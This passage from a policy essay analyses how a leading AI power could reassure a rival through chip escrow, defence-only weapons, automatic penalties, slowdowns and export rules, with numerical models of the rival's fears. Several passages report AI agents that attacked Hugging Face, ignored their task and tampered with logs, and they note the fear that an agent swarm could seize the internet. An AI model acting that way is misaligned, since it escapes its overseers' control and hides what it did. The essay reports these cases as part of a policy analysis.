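In an escrow, a third party holds assets and returns them only if their owner keeps its promise. Rulers used to give hostages for the same purpose. In 1748 Britain agreed to return Cape Breton Island to France and sent two noblemen to Paris as hostages until it had done so. Unlike a promise to hand over an island, a promise not to dominate is never complete, so a leader that gets its deposit back after five years can wait until then and attack.

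Patell and Guest prefer a deposit that never has to be returned because its owner can keep using it. The leader could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. If the leader attacked the rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the host could return the deposit a long, fixed time after the leader's AI reached an agreed level, which would give the rival a limited period of safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

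It is also hard to decide how large the deposit should be. In this illustration, which uses invented figures, dominating the rival is worth 100 to the leader.

| | Today | After tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's economy | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fixed deposit | 10 | 10 |
| Deposit as a share of the economy | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that an attempt at dominance succeeds | 5% | 90% |
| Expected gain from an attempt | 5 | 90 |

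Today the deposit is worth twice the expected gain, so it deters the leader. After tenfold growth it is worth a ninth of the expected gain, and the leader would hardly notice losing it. (The illustration leaves out what the leader would lose in a failed attempt, which also shrinks as its chance of success rises.)

As one remedy, Patell and Guest mention increasing the deposit as the economy grows. If the deposit stays at 10% of the economy, it reaches 100, which is enough. But most of it falls due when the leader is already close to dominance and has least reason to pay. The rival would have to treat a missed payment as a breach and respond while it still could. Patell and Guest also suggest assets that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Losing its founding documents might embarrass a government, but seems very unlikely to stop one set on ruling the world.

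Chips abroad keep their value better, since the leader's growth depends on them, but only if their share of its compute stays high. Suppose 30 of the leader's 100 units of compute are abroad, and it doubles the 70 at home every year without adding any abroad. The share abroad falls to 18% after one year, 10% after two and 5% after three. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require a fixed share abroad, and inspectors would have to count the chips at home.

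An aggressive leader might also take its deposit back by force. As a partial remedy, Patell and Guest suggest that the host destroy the deposit as soon as it notices an attack on the rival, so that the leader would have to attack the rival and seize the deposit at the same time. If the leader had an even chance of recovering the deposit intact, the expected penalty would halve, and a deposit of 100 would have to become 200 to compensate. The host would also have to be willing to destroy the property of the most powerful state in the world, and to resist pressure from a rival that wanted the chips destroyed without good cause.

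### Weapons that can only defend

Active shields, a term from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in attack. A system might fire only after its sensors confirm an enemy attack. A simpler version uses geofencing, which restricts a weapon to a permitted area. Patell and Guest give the example of an American Minuteman III missile that disables itself if it enters the rival's airspace, even though its target is within range.

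States already fit some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised firing. These locks restrain individual officers but not the government that holds the codes. A lock that restrained the government would have to withstand the people who own and maintain the weapon and can take it apart.

The rival would need to know that the locks were real, that nobody had tampered with them, and that the leader wasn't building unlocked weapons elsewhere. Locked weapons would also have to make up most of the arsenal, or the leader could attack with the rest. The guarantee doesn't have to be complete, though. Patell and Guest argue that the rival's calculation would change if a defensive strike would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail.

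The sensors are the weakest part of an active shield. The leader could unlock the weapons by feeding the sensors signs of an attack that never happened. The rival could hide a real attack from them and leave the leader defenceless. Each side would also argue for trigger conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A geofence is easier to agree on and harder to fool, because the weapon only has to determine its location, not who started the war. But a geofence can't stop a cyberattack or an influence operation.

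Some purely defensive weapons would make the rival less safe. A missile shield that fired only at incoming missiles would satisfy the rule, but a good enough one would also stop the rival from retaliating after the leader attacked with other weapons. This worry was behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. An agreement on active shields would therefore have to restrict some weapons that can't be used to start a war.

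### Automatic loss after a first strike

With automatic degradation, the leader connects some of its own vital assets to sensors that would lock or destroy them if the leader struck first. Patell and Guest's toy example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. They add that a cruder, manual version may already exist, since American agencies reported in 2024 that the Chinese state hackers Volt Typhoon had lasting access to critical US infrastructure.

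The two states could negotiate how much the leader would lose and for how long. A temporary lock would be easier for the leader to accept, but a leader that expected to win in a week wouldn't be deterred by losing its data centres for a month afterwards. The loss would also have to come soon enough to interrupt the attack, or be large enough to outweigh what the leader would gain from it.

False alarms are a greater danger here than with active shields, because a mistake would cripple the leader in peacetime. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the chance of a real first strike is 0.5% in a given year, and that the sensors detect 95% of real strikes and have a 1% chance each year of raising a false alarm. Only about a third of alarms would then be genuine. The rival would also gain by causing a false alarm. Forging a signed electronic message is harder than jamming one, but Patell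 and Guest think that with physical sensors, such as radar or seismic stations, it may be easier to fake an attack than to conceal one.

The leader would want someone to be able to cancel a mistaken penalty. But whoever held that power would become the leader's first target, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could probably force them to use it.

### The snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

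The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and inspections and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Russia and China can veto the Council's decisions, so either could have blocked new sanctions if Iran cheated. The negotiators avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would restore them.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, any participant could notify the Security Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing sanctions relief. Otherwise the old sanctions came back, so a single veto could restore them but not prevent their return. This procedure became known as snapback, and its text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Iran stated in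 advance that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping the deal.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its own sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Snapback gave Iran no remedy, because it could only restore sanctions on Iran. Iran's only means of pressure was to stop meeting its own commitments, which it began to do in 2019. Despite having left the deal, the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected its notification, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*.

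France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which the Council rejected on 26 September, and the sanctions returned that weekend.

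So the mechanism worked ten years after it was written, against the wishes of two permanent members. But the penalty depended on governments to carry it out. Russia and China disputed the legal basis for triggering the mechanism, and Iran argued that the Europeans had lost the right to trigger it because they had in effect left the deal, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran responded by moving to suspend an agreement with the inspectors, so the penalty threatened to leave other states knowing less about Iran's programme.

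A rival in AI could copy the reversed vote. The host of an escrow might have to forfeit the deposit unless a council agreed within days that the leader had done nothing wrong. The leader, rather than the rival, would then have to win the vote. But under the Iran deal, an accusation was enough to start the 30-day countdown. That is tolerable for sanctions, which governments can lift again, but much less so for a device that destroys data centres. Thirty days would also be far too long if an attack could succeed in hours.

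The American withdrawal is the more discouraging part of the precedent. The deal had an automatic penalty for the weaker state but none for the strongest, which left when a new president disliked the terms. The devices in this section would have to bind the strongest state.

### Unbound systems, successors and permanent rules

A device reassures the rival only if the leader has no equally capable system that the device doesn't bind. This is another negative claim, and Patell and Guest expect that verifying it might require tracking large amounts of compute throughout the United States. A leader that refused a cap because it disliked inspection would then have to accept much the same inspection.

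Even if every existing system is bound, one of them could help build an unbound system. Patell and Guest consider a rule that makes each system refuse to help develop a successor that lacks the same rule. They also suggest, more speculatively, that any attempt to build systems without the lock could trigger automatic penalties. Both ideas require developers to control AI behaviour through many generations of systems, and they can't yet do so reliably for one generation.

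Patell and Guest warn that if the method did work, the technology that could permanently protect state sovereignty could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. Even a well-meant rule could do harm, because a system that could never help violate a state's sovereignty might also refuse to help stop a government from massacring its own people.

Agreements normally correct such mistakes by changing the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that this makes a treaty harder to train into a model than a fixed rule, such as a ban on making biological weapons. The model would have to accept genuine amendments and reject forged ones, including forgeries by its own government. Requiring the rival's electronic signature for every change might help, but the rival could then block sensible corrections or demand something in return for them.

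An expiry date would also limit the harm from a bad rule. The snapback provisions were due to lapse after ten years, and a similar limit would suit a rival that expected to catch up by then. If the rival was still behind, the leader could wait for the rule to expire and would then no longer be bound by it.

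## Assurances that ease one fear and deepen the other

A leader will usually find it easier to offer safety measures than to limit its own power. But a safer project is also more likely to succeed, and a rival that fears dominance fears that success. Measures that help the rival keep up ease the fear of dominance but deepen the fear of losing control, because they put more people in a position to cause an accident.

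### When safety makes the rival worse off

The rival's expected loss from waiting was q × C + (1 − q) × h × D, where q is the chance of lost control, h is the chance of domination, and C and D are the rival's losses from each. Suppose a safety assurance cuts q from 0.3 to 0.05 and changes nothing else. As before, h is 0.4, D is 80, and the rival acts if the total exceeds 30.

| What the rival expects from an accident | q | Part from loss of control | Part from dominance | Total |
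|---|---|---|---|---|
| General catastrophe (C = 100) | 0.3 | 30 | 22.4 | 52.4 |
| General catastrophe (C = 100) | 0.05 | 5 | 30.4 | 35.4 |
| Containable accident (C = 20) | 0.3 | 6 | 22.4 | 28.4 |
| Containable accident (C = 20) | 0.05 | 1 | 30.4 | 31.4 |

The rival that expects a catastrophe gains a lot from the assurance but still acts, because the dominance part alone now exceeds 30. The assurance also causes the rival that expects a containable accident to act, when it would otherwise have waited.

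Rearranging the expression shows when this happens. It equals:

h × D + q × (C − h × D)

When safety work makes an escape less likely, it makes a working system in the leader's hands more likely by the same amount, so the rival exchanges a loss of C for an expected loss of h × D. Lowering q therefore lowers the total if C is larger than h × D and raises it if C is smaller. Here h × D is 32, and each percentage point off q lowers the first rival's total by 0.68 and raises the second's by 0.12.

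With C at 100 and D at 80, the condition can't hold even for a rival certain of being subjugated. It can hold only if the rival thinks an accident would be less bad than subjugation. The rival might expect the damage to fall mostly on the leader, and the accidents of 2026 give it some reason to expect that, since nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. A government might also care more about staying in power than about anything else that could happen to its country. If it sets D at 100 and C at 60, safety work makes it worse off once h is above 0.6.

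Chen Yixin, the state security minister, did not include AI escaping its makers' control among the six risks he listed, so his ministry may be close to the rival that fears AI dominance. Xi's insistence on human control suggests that others in Beijing fear losing control of AI.

### How safety work adds to the leader's power

So far h has stayed fixed, but making a system reliable can raise it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored their task and tampered with logs, and no general would trust such a system with a weapon or a secret operation. Training that fixed those faults would make it suitable for both. For the rival that expects a catastrophe, the cut in q brings expected loss below the original 52.4 only while h stays below about 0.62.

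Safety research can also speed up development. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers began partly as safety research, and it helped to turn raw language models into products like ChatGPT. Methods that keep an agent on task for days would be just as useful to a developer trying to move fast. This matters to a rival that is waiting because it expects the leader's project to fail harmlessly. With q at 0.05 and C at 100, the rival waits as long as it puts the chance of harmless failure above about 15%. A joint research programme that made the project nearly certain to work would remove that reason to wait.

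Putting a country's most advanced AI work into one guarded state project has a similar double effect. Companies would no longer race each other, thieves would have fewer targets, and inspectors would have one site to visit. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, so a rival would be unlikely to see a second one as a safety measure. Better security would also make later sabotage harder, which gives a frightened rival a reason to act before the move is complete.

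*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of humans losing control of AI and of one person or company holding too much power. Concentrating AI development would help with the first danger but could make the second worse, even for the leading country's own citizens.

### The slowdown that Amodei proposed

A slowdown by the leading countries delays the outcome the rival fears, which makes it seem the least threatening safety measure. Whether it reassures the rival depends on how the gap between them changes during the slowdown.

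On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mainly because he feared loss of control. AI had begun to build its own successors, and he had seen in the Hugging Face attack what a badly trained swarm of agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. He proposed that developers take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had, but he did not propose a halt. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

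His plan had three steps. Evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that this would give developers time without sacrificing the American lead.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage on China, in which Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could overtake them if they slowed by more. Amodei expected such projects to run accident risks that American companies were working to prevent. He also thought that, even without an accident, the projects would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-run drones. He therefore holds both fears about China, in much the same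 form as the expression above.

According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei asked Washington to protect the lead by not selling China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and by acting against chip smuggling and the rental of chips in foreign data centres. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

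For the leader, slowing down and restricting chips fit together. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after a unilateral American pause. American developers could therefore slow by only about six months without losing their lead, and the year or two that Amodei wanted would need a longer lead, which chip restrictions might provide. The rival sees a leader that becomes safer and also moves further ahead. If this raised h from 0.4 to 0.5 while q fell to 0.05, the rival that expects a catastrophe would have an expected loss of 43, down from 52.4 but still enough to make it act. For the rival that expects a containable accident, the loss would rise from 28.4 to 39.

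A slowdown may not require restrictions on the rival. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. If so, the United States could slow by more than its present lead without being overtaken. The size of the effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models, and Beijing disputes the extent of that reliance.

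The lead is also hard to measure. Bauschard points out that one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, and that the ranking can change from one month to the next. Democracies would therefore find it difficult to apply a rule that they may slow "by the amount of the lead," and Beijing would be unable to check whether they had followed it.

### How Beijing answered

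Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. An editorial in the state-run Global Times, quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, called it a "Cold War playbook" intended to protect an American monopoly.

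These replies were mostly about dominance. The editorial did mention loss of control, but to argue that excluding China from global AI innovation would make losing control more likely. One would expect this tactic from a rival that fears dominance. The claim may still be partly true, and evidence from games and models bears on it.

Stan notes that the commerce ministry treated one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. This was partly understandable, because the American government backed only one of Amodei's two proposals, the one that Beijing disliked. American restrictions on chips were already in force, while President Trump rejected the slowdown within two days.

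The Global Times also quoted researchers who made a more careful case. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation but wants to hold China back and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That competition is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether Amodei's warnings are correct.

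From outside China, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes nearly the same criticism as Xiang. It points out that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Amodei did set out four levels of possible coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. A pause that bound both sides could ease both of Beijing's fears about an American superintelligence, but the ban would ease neither, so the levels begin with what matters least to a rival that fears dominance.

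In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the new incident channel between the two governments and still described his third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

Observers disagree about whether China would have raced anyway. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and they want the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, without provoking a race. If they are right, restrictions justified by a Chinese race might help to start one. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is one company's plan, but Beijing has not stopped it.

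### A cap on one side only

On 16 November the US Commerce Department released a rule on foreign data centres much like the one Amodei had asked for. Earlier restrictions covered chip shipments to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Malaysia. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The new rule is meant to close that route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

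Under American export rules, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure those rules use, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. On the assumptions used earlier for the draft treaty on superintelligence, 750 such chips would reach the treaty's training limit in about 16 days. The American rule therefore allows far more computing power than the treaty would, though the treaty would bind both countries.

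The rule also covers chips used to train models for Chinese companies, and data centres that already serve those companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is an American company.

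Export controls of this kind cap the rival's compute but not the leader's. In the earlier illustration, a mutual freeze with the leader at 5 units and the rival at 1 kept the rival's share at 17%. An open race to 20 units against 2 would cut that share to 9%, and controls that held the rival at 1 unit while the leader grew to 20 would cut it to about 5%. A rival that fears dominance would be better off in the open race than under the controls.

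The timing made this worse. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen for coordination on AI safety. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. The commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and warned of countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The two presidents were still cordial, but Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips were unchanged.

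The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the department's announcement. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with China. Chinese negotiators will therefore discuss the danger of accidents with an official whose department has just tightened the limits on their chips, and they have good reason to treat the talks and the limits as one policy.

The effect on accidents is less clear. A rival with fewer chips trains weaker systems, which can do less damage if they escape. But a rival that is falling behind may also take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round they could develop safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most steps at the end won. Falling behind led participants to develop unsafely.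 They weren't risking a national disaster, so this is only a hint about how governments would behave.

Suppliers will have to record who uses large amounts of computing power abroad under the rule, and Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These records may also be useful for checking a cap that bound both sides, since inspectors would need much the same information.

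### Parity, open models and the race

Lifting the restrictions would ease the fear of dominance, but it might also bring back the danger that Amodei wants to reduce. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the greatest risks come from a tight race, in which each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get superintelligence first. With a lead, the leader could spend the extra months on safety. The argument assumes that it would use the time that way, though having a lead doesn't oblige it to.

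*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this with a model that has not yet been peer-reviewed. Two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough, both race. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. If both fear catastrophe enough, they can both pause, although each may need to trust that the other will.

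In a simplified version, two equal states have agreed to pause, and each expects an even chance of winning safely later. A state that breaks the pause faces a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise wins. If the winner takes everything, the pause holds only if each state thinks a catastrophe is at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser keeps 30% of what victory is worth, the threshold falls to 1.3 times.

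Reducing what the winner gains therefore makes a pause easier without giving anyone more dangerous technology. Trump's line that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes that the winner takes the whole prize, and the New Indian Express points out that this assumption leaves the least room for agreement.

Roussel and colleagues expect a growing fear of catastrophe to make a moratorium more likely. But the states in their model can't sabotage each other, and in the expression the same fear makes sabotage more attractive. If warnings persuaded the rival that it would lose 100 instead of 20 in an accident, its expected loss would rise from 28.4 to 52.4. A leader that spreads alarm about its own technology should therefore have an offer of joint limits ready.

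The New Indian Express takes the model to mean that the laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply won't stop it. The claim about chips goes a little too far, because the laggard races only while it sees some chance of overtaking, and chips affect that chance. But a rival that has lost all hope of catching up is the most likely to consider sabotage instead.

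Suppose parity in access to chips cuts h from 0.4 to 0.1, while the tighter race raises q from 0.3 to 0.4. The expected loss falls from 52.4 to 44.8, but the rival still acts. With h at 0.1, it would wait only if q fell to about 0.24. Some of the risk measured by q would come from the rival's own project, though, and the rival could reduce that part only by slowing down, not by attacking the leader.

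Openly publishing model weights does the most to counter dominance, and some people in Chinese AI want it for that reason. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies hold the best AI and everyone else has only weak versions, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to be one of those companies. He wants the most advanced models to be open and cheap for everybody. He worries more about companies than about the United States, but he would see a state that dominated others through AI in much the same way.

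The loss of safety is severe, because the leader's tests, containment and off-switch protect nobody once anyone with enough chips can run a copy. The leader would still be keeping all its safety promises, but it would no longer control the system.

Parity would also frighten the leader. Amodei fears Chinese drones as the rival fears American dominance, and an American government that shared his fear might consider preventive action of its own.

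### Each assurance against both fears

The table gives the likely direction of each assurance's effect if the leader offers it alone. One-sided caps are included because leaders sometimes present them as safety measures.

| Measure | Fear of loss of control | Fear of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Verified safety practices | Eases it, as far as the rival trusts the tests | Can deepen it, because the system becomes more usable |
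| Incident channel | Eases it a little | Hardly changes it |
| Joint power to halt | Eases it | Eases it until the leader can ignore a halt |
| Jointly owned project | Eases it | Eases it if no member can seize the project |
| Promises and laws of restraint | Hardly change it | Ease it a little |
| Slowdown by the leader alone | Eases it | Eases it if the gap narrows |
| Freeze at the present ratio | Eases it | Stops the gap growing, but keeps the rival inferior |
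| Equal ceiling above the rival's present level | Can deepen it, because there are two large projects | Eases it if the rival can get the chips |
| Equal cut | Eases it | Eases it most, if the leader can't rebuild quickly |
| One-sided cap on the rival | Uncertain | Deepens it |
| Shared income and medicines | Hardly change it | Ease it a little, but can create dependence |
| Shared chips or weights | Can deepen it | Ease it, if the rival can't lose them |
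| Model rules that protect sovereignty | Ease it a little if the model follows rules reliably | Ease it while nobody can remove the rules |
| Escrow and automatic penalties | Can deepen it, through false alarms | Ease it while the penalty still hurts |

An equal cut and genuine joint control work well against both the fear of AI dominance and the fear of losing control, but they are the measures a confident leader is least willing to accept. A leader that won't accept either has to combine measures whose faults offset each other.

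### Pairing a safety measure with a limit

Suppose the leader cuts q to 0.05 and gives up enough to lower h from 0.4 to 0.2. The rival that expects a catastrophe now faces 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 80 = 20.2, and it waits. The rival that expects a containable accident faces 16.2 and waits too. The leader therefore doesn't need to know which one it is dealing with.

The order in which the leader delivers the two halves matters, because the rival can act in between.

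| Stage | Expects a catastrophe, safety first | Expects a catastrophe, limits first | Expects a containable accident, safety first | Expects a containable accident, limits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any assurance | 52.4 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| After one half | 35.4 | 41.2 | 31.4 | 17.2 |
| After both halves | 20.2 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

A leader will want to start with safety, which requires it to give up less, and leave the limits until last. Only in that order does the rival that expects a containable accident reach a stage where it acts. The other rival starts above 30, and neither order brings it below 30 by the halfway point, so it needs both assurances quickly or a believable schedule for the second.

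The limit that has to come early may be fairly small. With C at 20, the leader can cut q to 0.17 before the total reaches 30, even if h stays at 0.4. Lowering h to 0.38 would let the leader cut q to 0.05. Nobody can measure a foreign government's beliefs this finely, so a real leader would need a wider margin. But the arithmetic suggests that a modest early concession on dominance could make a large safety programme welcome to the rival instead of alarming.

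If the rival would lose only 10 from covert sabotage, the requirement is much stricter. With C at 100 and q at 0.05, h would have to fall below about 0.07. A few promises and a chip quota would not achieve that, so the leader would have to offer something close to an equal cut or a binding device.

A package for the United States and China might move through stages like these:

| Stage | The leader would concede | The rival would concede |
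|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A list of its largest chip sites, and no new chip restrictions during the talks | A list of its own sites, including capacity it rents abroad |
| Monitored sales | Licences for a fixed yearly quantity of chips | Monitors at the sites that receive them, and action against smuggling |
| Tests | Checks of its strongest models by neutral experts | The same checks on its own models |
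| Ceiling | An end to its growth at an agreed level | An end to its own growth at an agreed level, and to any preparations for sabotage |

Monitored sales address the main fault of sharing chips, because the rival's project comes under inspection as it grows. They also answer Lizzi Lee's question about what safety cooperation could mean while the United States withholds computing power, because the rival would get chips in return for accepting inspections. The rival would have to let foreigners into its data centres and accept remaining behind for some time. The leader would have to accept a smaller lead and some risk that the chips end up in military use.

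The package can begin with things that outsiders can count. In 1963 the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which states could not reliably detect. The New Indian Express uses that example against Amodei's "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. Chips and power lines are easier to see, so the first two stages don't depend on telling those two activities apart.

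Washington has shown some willingness to bargain over chips. In November Trump suggested that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics. Sales on that schedule would do little to limit American dominance, because China would always be buying chips that the United States had already replaced. The concession would be worth more to Beijing if an agreement fixed the quantity and the maximum delay in return for inspections.

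The American side of such a deal would be easy to undo. The rule of 16 November overturned the department's previous advice without a new law, and another administration could cancel sales just as easily. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing should therefore insist on a commitment approved by Congress, or at least take delivery of the chips before it gives up anything it can't get back. Washington can ask that the monitors be in place before the first shipment.

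Keeping the AI dialogue inside the trade talks might help here because Bessent can discuss chips and inspections in the same negotiation. Negotiators in separate safety talks would have nothing to offer a government that mainly fears being dominated. However, tariff disputes could disrupt the incident channel if it is part of the trade talks.
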